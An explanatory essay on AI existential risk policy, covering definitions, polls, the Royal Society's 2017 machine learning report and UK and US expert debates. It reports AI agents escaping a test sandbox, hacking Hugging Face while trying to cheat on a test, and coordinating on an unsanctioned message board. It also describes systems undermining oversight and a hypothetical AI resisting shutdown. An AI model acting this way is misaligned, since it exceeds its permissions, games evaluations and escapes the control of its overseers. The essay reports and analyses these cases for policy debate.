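# Should governments do more about existential risk from AI? What experts and the public have said

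## What it means to treat existential risk from AI as a policy priority

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems drive humanity to extinction, or leave people alive but with permanently and drastically reduced future prospects. Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried about machines taking control, but researchers only began asking governments to make the risk a priority in the mid-2010s. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority". Others have answered that the risk is remote, that nobody can measure it, or that it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. People in this dispute often use the same words to mean different things, especially "doing more".

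### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or could cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of his four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives without ever reaching its technological potential, reaches it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins what it has.

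Hypothetical cases show how extinction, existential and catastrophic outcomes differ. If an engineered virus kills everyone on Earth, that is extinction, which is also an existential outcome. If one government uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, everywhere and forever, the outcome is existential even if nobody dies. If an AI-assisted attack cuts off electricity across a continent for a winter and millions freeze or starve, the outcome is catastrophic, meaning that the harm is very large but humanity could still recover.

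To explain why extinction is different from a disaster that kills almost everyone, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Many people disagree with him. They can still want governments to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive, but they have less reason to rank it far above other mass deaths.

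Congress put a narrower definition in the U.S. Code (2022), which limits existential risk to the potential for human extinction and so excludes the unshakeable dictatorship. A separate term, global catastrophic risk, covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Most opinion polls also cover only extinction, so they are a poor guide to what people think of the other existential outcomes.

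### Two routes to disaster

Researchers usually describe two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The first is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine oversight, tend to do so, and have enough access to cause harm. Harmful tendencies can arise without anyone intending them. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts a passive form of loss of control, in which people cede control without the systems seizing it. The second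 way is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses AI to cause harm, for example by making a biological weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on evidence from before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the necessary capabilities. Some of the experts it covers find the scenario implausible, while others think it likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve attention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found only "weak plausibility" but still supported continued monitoring, partly because better measurement helps prevent both overreaction and inaction. People who think the risk is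 low can therefore still support doing something about it, though much depends on what is proposed.

### Five things "more must be done" can mean

1. More money for research. This binds no company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* covers the sort of work it could pay for, such as finding out how often, and why, AI systems use whatever ability they have to undermine human control.
2. Safety standards with independent testing. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated their own plans for managing the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but most such measures were voluntary. The demand here is for rules a company cannot waive and testers it does not employ. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed federal standards and continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals in Congress.
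3. International coordination. This runs from cooperation between national AI safety institutes, which already have a network for it, up to a treaty. The thought is that a strict rule in one country may just move the work to another.
4. A slowdown. In the mild version a company holds back a model until its safeguards catch up; OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts a need for "pacing capabilities when needed". In the strong version all frontier development halts. A US group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for that in December 2026.
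5. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability in nearly every field. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent one.

This order runs only roughly from mild to strict. A ban on superintelligence could let companies keep improving ordinary models, which a halt to all frontier work would not.

Some people accept one item and reject the next. A software engineer who doubts that AI will ever escape control can back research and testing, since either might show at little expense that she is wrong, and still oppose a slowdown because it would delay new medicines. A defence official might want strict tests at home but reject a treaty that he expects rivals to break. People who support the same item may also disagree about what it requires. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for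 internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord resembles the second item, but it will not satisfy people who want the law to require independent testing.

People also disagree about when governments should act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The dilemma applies fully to a ban but mostly not to research funding, which produces evidence whether or not the risk turns out to be serious.

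### Absolute and relative priority

A person might readily agree when a pollster asks whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a government priority. The same person might
 then rank it last when asked to order it alongside rents, hospitals, schools and crime.

His two answers are consistent. The opening question was an absolute priority question, meaning he was asked whether a risk deserves action without having to weigh it against anything else. The ranking was a relative priority question, in which people weigh the risk against other concerns or against something they would have to give up. Advocates and opponents of action can both quote him truthfully, using his "yes" and his ranking respectively.

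Real survey questions are often less clear-cut than these. Shortly after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its 2023 statement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the wording to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% agreed (*New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*). The statement places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't ask people to choose between them, so it is closer to an absolute question. Some respondents ranked the risks against other priorities anyway. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned that other priorities were more important, and climate change came up especially often (*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*). Giving this reason doesn't mean they thought the danger was imaginary.

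Pollsters also measure salience, meaning how readily people name an issue unprompted or how much it affects their vote. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the autumn congressional elections, against 84% for the economy. AI came eleventh of sixteen issues. This comparison is a useful check on the large majorities produced by questions about one issue alone. It is not quite a ranking, because voters could call all sixteen issues very important, and Pew asked about AI in general rather than extinction specifically. The result makes it doubtful that many people vote on existential risk, but it doesn't show where they would place it among other issues.

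Experts also rank risks differently depending on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when the specialists each picked their top three concerns, but twentieth by their ratings of severity. Part of the gap may arise because they rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but chose their top concerns from the full list.

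Relative questions don't simply reveal people's true priorities, because the results depend on what else is on the list. A low rank also doesn't mean that people want the government to do nothing. Few voters would put asteroid impacts near the top of any list, but hardly anyone minds that governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, even if it has not yet begun, and he says he will not try to settle the underlying moral dispute. A reader who doesn't share that assumption can find his reasoning valid and still not accept his conclusion.

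An open letter is good evidence only that particular people signed a particular statement. If they include leading scientists and the heads of the companies building the technology, that is enough to refute the claim that no serious person is worried. It can't be used to estimate what share of the field agrees, because nobody counts the people who read the letter and declined to sign.

Surveys can show what share of experts hold a view, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of disaster). Perhaps they would worry more if they read more of the research, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to read it. The correlation alone cannot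 distinguish between these explanations.

People can check a numerical forecast about a short-range question once the outcome is known. They can't do this for a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to check it. Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the matter typically put existential risk this century, from all causes, at 10–20%, and added that such estimates "rely heavily on subjective judgment". A good record on short-range questions is some reason to listen to a forecaster on long-range ones, but how much is disputed.

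A poll measures how a population answers a given wording at a given time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two results for the "global priority" sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, and in 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The populations, dates and settings all differ, so the gap has no single obvious cause, and neither number alone shows what people in general think. Majority agreement does not make the risk real, but it is relevant to what a government could do with public consent.

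A law can oblige someone to act, so its significance depends on the duty it creates. The 2022 provisions in the U.S. Code require the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. They do not require AI developers to change anything. The law's examples of threats include supervolcanoes and comets, and it covers AI only under "emerging technologies". Passing a law is evidence that legislators thought a risk warranted at least this much action, but it is weak evidence about the risk itself.

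### Why the question became pressing in 2026

At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) reliably completed some programming jobs of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but still failed at longer ones. In July, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to, and OpenAI said they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. METR, a research institute that investigated independently, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and about 1,200 traded messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging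 Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The company regained control, so the episode falls well short of the scenario that worries researchers most, but OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". By September, 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing "too fast". By December, AP reported, members of both parties in Congress were circulating bills to regulate it.

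## The Royal Society's 2017 report and its public dialogue

*Machine learning* (2017), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, made no recommendations about extinction. It came out of a project that the Society began in November 2015. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples and data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. For the same project, the polling company Ipsos MORI ran what the Society called the first public dialogue on machine learning. In a public dialogue, people learn about a subject and discuss it over hours or days before giving their views.

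The project's organisers decided early on how far ahead to look and which examples to discuss, so its findings can't show that leading scientists and the public saw no existential risk from AI in 2017.

### Why general AI fell outside the report

The Royal Society studied what machine learning could do over the next five to ten years and what might hold it back. It described machine learning as a route to "narrow AI", meaning systems that each learn a particular function. Even AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, was narrow in this sense. The Society thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, was "still some time from being delivered" and that nobody could say when it would be possible.

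That claim is about timing. In the same passage, the Society gave no opinion on whether general AI would be dangerous once it arrived. If a risk arises only with general AI, and general AI is more than ten years away, a study of the next ten years will leave that risk out, however large it is.

The Society recommended action on automation even though nobody could measure its future effect on jobs, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the omission. Among the estimates it quoted, one put 35% of British jobs at high risk over the coming decades, and another put only 10% of jobs as consisting mostly of tasks that machines could already do. The Society thought no single study had captured what would happen, but it still asked for "no regrets" steps, such as teaching more people to work with data, that would be useful however the forecasts turned out. One difference is that automation had already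 begun, while there were no examples of general AI. The London borough of Enfield, for instance, was using a "virtual employee" called Amelia to answer residents' routine queries.

Some press coverage presented the short horizon as reassuring. IBTimes UK's *Will robots take over our jobs?* described the Society's call for action as an antidote to "fear mongering about the future dangers of artificial intelligence", and listed among its key points that "Humans will always be in control", a promise that does not appear in the Society's passage on general AI.

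The ten years after publication run to April 2027, so they include the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The Society did not foresee anything like it, but it noted two weaknesses of machine learning that are relevant to such behaviour. Systems lacked common sense, so when they failed they might "fail in a serious or brittle manner", and they had only a limited grasp of what people intended. The Society listed both as limits on what the technology could be used for. Researchers who worry about loss of control think these weaknesses become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

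The research the Society wanted funded also included ways to explain a system's decisions, make systems robust and keep them secure. People worried about existential risk want money for much of this too, but the Society's reason was that progress would help to keep the public's confidence. It supported a version of the mildest demand, more money for research, without relying on the argument from existential risk.

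The project's events don't seem to have filled the gap. The Society counted 15,000 attendances at its public events and reached about 500 practitioners through channels that included a workshop at the 2016 Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference, a hackathon and a meeting with the environment department. None of these events has existential risk as its stated subject. In November 2017, Craig presented the project at a meeting on whether the technology was "an opportunity or a threat". Her slides, *Machine learning* (Craig, 2017), cited a 2014 government report on innovation and risk and listed questions people ask, starting with who benefits and who carries the risks. That is a reasonable question to ask about extinction too, where everyone carries the risk, but the five areas for action on her slides were data, skills, business, society and research.

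### "Careful stewardship" and rules by sector

The report's most widely repeated phrase was "careful stewardship". The launch announcement, University of Oxford's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), called for it over the next ten years. The phrase is mainly about who gets the economic gains, though out of context it could pass for an early warning about dangerous AI. The Royal Society expected machine learning to raise productivity and worried that most of the gains might go to a few people and companies while others lost their jobs. It recommended that society give "urgent consideration" to how the benefits might be shared. Advocates of action on existential risk who quote either phrase in support are misusing it.

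On regulation, the Society wanted a new framework for the use of data but opposed one for machine learning as such. It gave three reasons:

1. Machine learning algorithms are just computer programs. Nobody proposes a single set of rules for every use of computer programming, and one for every use of machine learning would be just as unwieldy.
2. Most uses are uncontroversial. A retailer that recommends products, or a company that cuts its warehouse's energy bill, needs no new rules beyond the existing law and proper use of data.
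3. The difficult questions depend on the setting. Transport bodies know how to test vehicles, medical regulators know how to validate a diagnostic tool, and financial regulators know about lending.

This is a strong argument about the systems of 2017. A program that reads breast cancer scans and one that suggests films raise few of the same safety problems, and a regulator responsible for both would probably understand neither well.

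The argument is much weaker when applied to loss of control, because it assumes that danger comes from how somebody uses a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a developer's internal test, not driving a car, treating a patient or approving a loan, so none of the Society's three example regulators would have had an obvious reason to monitor them. People who want rules for frontier AI think that some of the danger comes from what a general-purpose model can do, before anyone uses it in a particular sector.

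A defender of the Society could reply that it allowed for this. It accepted that some applications might need new frameworks, provided these were specific to their context, and training the most capable models could count as a context of its own. That seems a fair reading, though nothing in the recommendations suggests the Society had it in mind. Anyone who cites the 2017 report against frontier AI rules today would need to show that its reasons still apply to models that can do thousands of different jobs.

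### What the public knew and feared

Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) combined a survey, group discussions and an online community. Interviewers visited 978 people across the UK at home between 22 January and 8 February 2016, and the company weighted the results to match the population. In March, groups in Birmingham and London each met on a Friday evening and all day Saturday. Two other groups met for a shorter evening session, one in Oxford for people comfortable with technology and one in Huddersfield for people who relied heavily on services such as the NHS and employment support. The online community, which 244 people signed up to, ran five weeks of activities over three months.

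Only 9% of the people surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew at least a fair amount about it. But the Royal Society reported that 89% had heard of at least one of eight machine learning applications, most often computers that recognise speech and answer questions.

Respondents were evenly divided on whether the benefits of machine learning outweighed the risks. Few had heard of it, so their answers are best treated as first reactions. The answers also don't show how people would have weighed the benefits against a chance of extinction. When asked who should be accountable when machine learning goes wrong, 32% named the organisation that the operator and machine work for and 3% named the machine, so most people seem to have thought of machine learning as a tool that someone owns.

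Ipsos MORI found four main types of concern in the discussions. The first was harm, such as a crash in a driverless car or a wrong diagnosis. The second was replacement, which covered losing one's job and losing skills such as reading a map. The third was depersonalisation, meaning the loss of human contact or of activities participants loved. One participant in Birmingham said of poetry that "it saved me", and did not want a machine to write it. The fourth was restriction, the worry that an algorithm might misjudge people by lumping them in with others and then narrow their choices, for example by steering a child towards one career too early.

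All four happen to particular people while society continues. Earlier polling suggests that the British public also didn't rank machines by how much destruction they could cause. In a 2014 survey that Ipsos MORI cites, 72% supported using robots for military purposes, while 14% supported using them to care for children. Ipsos MORI connects the low figures for care with a fear of losing human contact. This is only weak evidence, because the question was about robots, and about support rather than danger. But someone worried mainly about catastrophe would probably have been more willing to support robots in childcare than in the military.

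### Whether anyone feared machines taking control

Control did come up, but mostly in forms that differ from the scenario in which an AI system escapes its makers.

When weighing up the examples, some participants focused on what Ipsos MORI called "relinquishing control to machines". A Londoner complained that "we're giving our responsibilities away to machines" and predicted lost skills and unemployment. This is close to the passive kind of loss of control, though the Londoner described a society that becomes less capable and did not suggest it would end.

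A small but vocal minority in every group feared almost the opposite, that machines would be too obedient. They suspected that governments and businesses wanted to replace people with machines because machines do as they are told. One participant imagined a future in which a machine took away anyone who spoke out against the system. This scenario is closer to an unshakeable dictatorship than to rogue AI.

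A participant in Birmingham made the remark closest to what safety researchers worry about, asking whether a machine that is taught ethics and then teaches itself might "transform the ethics into something you didn't expect". This is a decent lay statement of the problem that a system may learn something other than what its makers meant to teach it. But the remark came during the discussion of policy and ethics at the end of the events, so it isn't clearly an unprompted fear.

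Ipsos MORI warns that its discussions were meant to illustrate why people hold views, not to provide a reliable count of how many hold them. The evidence shows that some members of the public were uneasy about control in 2016, but it doesn't show what percentage were, or that anyone in the discussions connected this unease with extinction.

Participants also made several arguments that experts still use. A Londoner worried that "you can only regulate things when there's a problem", which is one half of the evidence dilemma. Someone in Huddersfield wanted an international body because data and technology cross borders, and others expected anything Britain banned to go ahead in countries with weaker rules. Most expected some government involvement but preferred a regulator independent of ministers. None of these views required a belief in existential risk, since people can also want independent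 oversight because they are worried about cars and credit ratings.

### How the examples steered the discussion

The organisers introduced machine learning through examples from eight areas: health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. Each example featured a system doing a recognisable job for somebody, such as spotting fraud for a bank or writing a poem, and none featured a system that resists correction. Participants rated driverless cars the riskiest for society and machine-written art the least risky. Those ratings make sense for this list, but they don't show how risky participants would have considered an AI that nobody could switch off.

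The examples also affected what people could say about rules. Ipsos MORI acknowledged that participants were used to discussing machine learning one case at a time, and so struggled to form a general view on ethics or regulation. The Royal Society then reported, as one of the clearest messages of the dialogue, that the public has no single view of machine learning and judges it by how it is used. That may well be true, but a dialogue built around separate uses was always likely to produce this finding, so it is weak evidence that the public shared the Society's preference for sector rules. The Society's own three reasons for that preference do not depend on the finding.

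Its vocabulary probably mattered as well. Participants often pictured robots that could learn at first, but after further discussion most were clear that machine learning was not the same as artificial intelligence. Someone who arrived with fears about AI could reasonably have concluded that those fears were off topic.

The organisers could have used the same method to ask about a disaster that kills everyone, since participants were able to discuss deaths caused by machines. In Birmingham they compared two imaginary futures, one in which human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year and another in which everyone travels in driverless cars and malfunctions cause 500. Many still wanted an assurance that driverless cars would cause no accidents before they thought them worth pursuing. The organisers reasonably left out questions about such a disaster because the project was about current and near-term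 uses.

However, participants repeatedly brought up the effect of machine learning on jobs, even though the organisers didn't raise it in the case studies. This suggests that the format did not stop people from voicing a worry they felt strongly, so the absence of extinction from the four main types of concern is some evidence that it was not prominent in people's minds in 2016. I would not put much weight on this, because the examples led much more directly to jobs than to extinction. A driverless car, for instance, readily raises the question of what taxi drivers will do for a living.

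## Expert debates before policymakers, 2014 to 2018

The Royal Society could leave general AI out of its report because the report covered only the next ten years. Three months after it was published, on the evening of 19 July 2017, four experts met in the UK Parliament to discuss "How do we make AI safe for humans?", a question with no such time limit.

### The July 2017 meeting

Two all-party parliamentary groups hosted the meeting, one on artificial intelligence and one on future generations. Such groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers and cannot make law. The astronomer Martin Rees chaired the meeting and asked the audience to consider how people in the 22nd century would view the subject.

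The main record is the hosts' summary, the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a nearly identical account. CSER researchers had worked with the students who founded the APPG, so the two accounts are best treated as one source. Both paraphrase the speakers, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of anyone's exact words.

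Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been a deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, expected AI to stay narrow. Machines would replace human intelligence in one domain after another, but people would still coordinate them and develop new ones. He therefore predicted a series of small shocks, without an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly designs better and better AI. His advice was to worry about people:

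- Machines won't seize control, but people may lose it by building systems too complex and interconnected to understand or secure.
- Machines won't attack humans, but humans will use them to attack each other, for instance with autonomous weapons.
- Machines won't oppress humans, but humans will build machines for surveillance and social control.

Because the problems were still growing slowly, Felten thought, governments could experiment and learn from the results.

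Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, also doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but she didn't think AI had to stay narrow. According to CSER, she doubted that any intelligence is more general than applying Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and AI systems could already do that. She argued that intelligence is limited because it is a physical process. Computation takes time, space and energy, so an algorithm can't do anything until someone builds and powers a machine to run it.

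Bryson expected AI to increase inequality by making individual workers easier to replace. She also wanted people and companies to stay responsible for their AI products, since courts can deter humans but not machines. If a company owed less compensation whenever it couldn't predict what its system would do, it would profit from careless engineering.

Nick Bostrom, by then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, told the meeting there was a very real chance that general AI superior to humans would emerge within a few decades. He said even people who thought this unlikely shouldn't ignore the risk. He pointed to deep learning, a kind of machine learning that doesn't require people to break a problem into parts first. Deep learning had already widened the range of problems AI could handle.

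His main concern was the control problem, meaning how to ensure that algorithms keep doing what people intended however powerful they become. He thought that without a solution, such systems were virtually certain to harm humanity eventually, and that the field had far fewer resources than the stakes justified. He also feared a race between companies and countries, and thought people might mistreat AI systems that deserve moral consideration.

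Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, argued that AI poses many separate risks, some near and some distant. Some come from misuse, and others from systems that no single person controls, such as the world economy. He was the most specific about what governments could regulate, and considered algorithms, hardware, data and talent. He thought rules on algorithms would probably fail because ideas spread. Hardware would be much easier to regulate because computing power is unevenly distributed and the countries that have it can control its use, but officials knew very little about what people were using it for. Data was already a subject of public debate. Governments were used to dealing with talent, meaning how a country educates and employs its AI engineers, but they treated it as a way to increase growth and paid little attention to risk.

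Unlike the rules by sector that the Royal Society preferred, a rule on hardware could apply while a company is still training a model.

### Disagreements of fact and of policy

Felten and Bostrom disagreed about whether AI was likely to become general within decades. Bryson rejected Felten's view that AI would stay narrow but shared his doubts about an intelligence explosion. Her physical argument shows that AI can't improve without limit, but not that the limit is low enough to be safe. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on a small energy budget. Her argument is more convincing as a reason to expect slower change, since somebody has to build the chips and power supplies first. Governments could see this construction happening and regulate it as Avin suggested.

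Much of the policy advice was compatible. Felten's fear of systems that nobody understands and Bostrom's control problem are both reasons to fund research on how AI systems work and how to correct them. Both men could also have accepted Bryson's rule on liability. The threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, but the rule does little about the worst outcomes because nobody could sue after an extinction. Her rule is also compatible with Bostrom's concern for digital minds, since the law could hold owners liable for harm their AI systems cause and also forbid cruelty to those systems, as it does with dogs.

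Felten and Bostrom disagreed more sharply about whether governments could rely on trial and error. Felten wanted governments to learn from problems while they were small, which works as long as people can still fix the cause of each failure. Bostrom thought they might not be able to if they lost control of a sufficiently capable system. Whether Felten's advice is safe therefore depends heavily on his forecast that AI will stay narrow. If it doesn't, people might not recover from the first serious failure. Felten's side can reasonably reply that small failures provide real evidence, while research on machines that nobody can build yet may turn out to be useless.

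### What governments and MPs concluded

Felten's position was already close to official US policy, which he had helped to write. He co-chaired the subcommittee that produced the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published in October 2016. The Council thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years, and agreed with the "consensus" of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. That word overstated the agreement among experts, since a footnote gave their estimates of the arrival date as ranging from 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future.

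The Council acknowledged that superintelligent machines might cause human extinction, but concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

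This is a good argument if the choice is only about research and ordinary safety work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the research recommendation and called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). But the argument fails for stricter measures. A treaty limiting the most powerful systems would be expensive and pointless if the fears were unfounded, but might be essential if they were justified. The Council could fairly answer that nobody in 2016 knew what such a treaty should limit.

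British MPs had been holding their own inquiry. At a hearing in May, recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the Labour MP Graham Stringer half-apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI could get out of control as it does in the film. Nick Jennings, representing the Royal Society's machine learning group, replied that no one in the room "would be troubled by that during their lifetime", because nobody knew how to build such a thing. Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, thought science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth. When Stringer pressed them about the more distant future, Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, said that good use and regulation of the technology would prevent those scenarios.

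Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague of Bostrom's, gave evidence next. He said that across several surveys, the average AI expert thought AI was as likely as not to reach human level in almost all domains by some point between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Jennings's confidence, since an MP who was 40 at the hearing would be only 74 in 2050. Both could still be right if human-level AI arrived and caused no trouble, but Jennings's reason for confidence was that it wouldn't arrive soon.

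The committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked whether it was too early to study how to verify what learning systems will do, or whether too few people were working on it. Cotton-Barratt said the problem was mostly too few people. He accepted that for most technologies it would be too early, because researchers learn more from technology that already exists. He thought AI was an exception because it might transform society drastically. That is a reason to accept a higher chance of wasted effort, but it doesn't show that early research will succeed. He advised MPs not to try to settle the long-term questions in law, but wanted them to check that any new rules would still work if AI became far more capable.

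Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, had made a similar case to British policymakers the year before, at an event described in the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Exchange* (2015). If people told a superintelligent system to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, he suggested, it might try to turn the whole Earth into a computer and stop anyone from switching it off, because both would help it calculate more digits. He thought general AI was highly unlikely within five to ten years, but warned that breakthroughs are hard to predict. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts have also expected progress too soon. According to the White House report, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat humans at chess within a decade, but it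 took 40 years.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the date on the White House report. The committee noted that experts still disagreed about whether general AI was possible. It quoted a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The committee thought it was too soon for sector-wide regulation but wanted careful scrutiny to begin immediately. Its acting chair, Tania Mathias, said that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact" in a statement quoted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

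The committee's main proposal was a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would set principles and advise the government on any limits AI development needed. The committee listed verification, safety and transparency among the issues needing serious attention, and these matter for loss of control as well as for driverless cars. It did not list extinction.

The House of Lords followed in 2018 with the select committee report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, and AI Standards Hub's *Official policy proposals and consultations* lists the government's formal response. The government doesn't have to act on a select committee's recommendations.

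### The Asilomar principles and the problem of small probabilities

None of these official documents gave a method for deciding how much effort an unlikely disaster deserves. The Future of Life Institute, a group that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered one in the 23 principles that came out of its January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. A principle on risk calls for "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact" and mentions existential risks in particular. Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is as serious as the certainty of ten.

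For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six AI researchers and philosophers about this principle. Bart Selman of Cornell found it very reasonable. He was "quite certain" the risk was above zero, and thought at least part of the field should take it seriously. Dan Weld of the University of Washington also endorsed the principle, but was uneasy that it seemed to imply a significant probability of existential disaster. He worried that general AI was distracting people from nearer dangers, which he thought depended more on what a system has the power to do than on how intelligent it is. He said AlphaGo "can't hurt anyone", whereas a far less intelligent program lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

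Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, objected that huge harms can dominate the calculation even when they are extremely unlikely. He gave the example of a 0.000001% probability, or one in 100 million. Multiplied by the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, this comes to 75 expected deaths, too few to justify reorganising a government. But if the calculation also includes everyone who might live in the future, perhaps a thousand trillion people, the same probability means ten million expected deaths. The principle can therefore require very little or a great deal, depending on how one answers the moral question about future lives that Bostrom had left unsettled.

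Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, objected that attention should be proportional to how much good it would do, not to the size of the risk. For instance, an asteroid too big to deflect deserves less work than a smaller one that engineers could push aside. Soares's rule is a better guide to spending, but it is harder to apply to AI safety because people must estimate the chance that the research succeeds as well as the chance of disaster.

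Somebody who thinks the risk is practically zero could sign the Asilomar principle and still do nothing about the risk. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, thought it was nearly that low. In April 2017 he took part in a British Academy debate chaired by the Royal Society's Claire Craig. In his opening statement, reproduced in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), he called out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy". His main example was a newspaper that had reported a dull meeting on robot ethics as a story about scientists fearing killer robots. This shows that the press exaggerated, but it is not much evidence about whether the risk is real.

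Winfield still wanted regulation. He thought AI needed the same kind of safety engineering as washing machines and aeroplanes, and that driverless cars should have their own regulator and accident investigators. His proposals were more concrete than the Asilomar principle, although he dismissed the risk it singled out.

### How the predictions have fared

Felten's forecast that AI would stay narrow looks wrong. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, so one model can write software, translate a contract and explain a blood test. His expectation that progress would be "broadly linear" also looks doubtful. In 2025, the length of the programming jobs that AI agents could do grew by roughly 20 minutes. If it had grown by that much every year until it reached half an hour, agents could not have done any programming in early 2024, but they already could. Faster progress need not lead to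 an intelligence explosion, and experts still disagree about whether one is coming.

His warning about systems too complex to understand or secure has held up better. The Hugging Face break-in fits that warning, since OpenAI missed the warning signs. But it doesn't fit his claim that the danger lies in humans using machines to attack each other, because the agents did something their makers never intended. That is a small example of Bostrom's control problem. Because OpenAI regained control, the episode can't confirm Bostrom's much stronger claim that uncontrolled systems are virtually certain to harm humanity.

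Bostrom was right to expect a race. In April 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee opened a hearing by describing a "frontier AI race", a global competition to build and control the most advanced systems (*Oral evidence*, 2026). That January, a peer had asked ministers to protect humanity from superintelligence, which he said companies were competing to develop. He feared there might be only about five years to act (Hansard, 2026). It is still unclear whether this competition will lead to a catastrophe.

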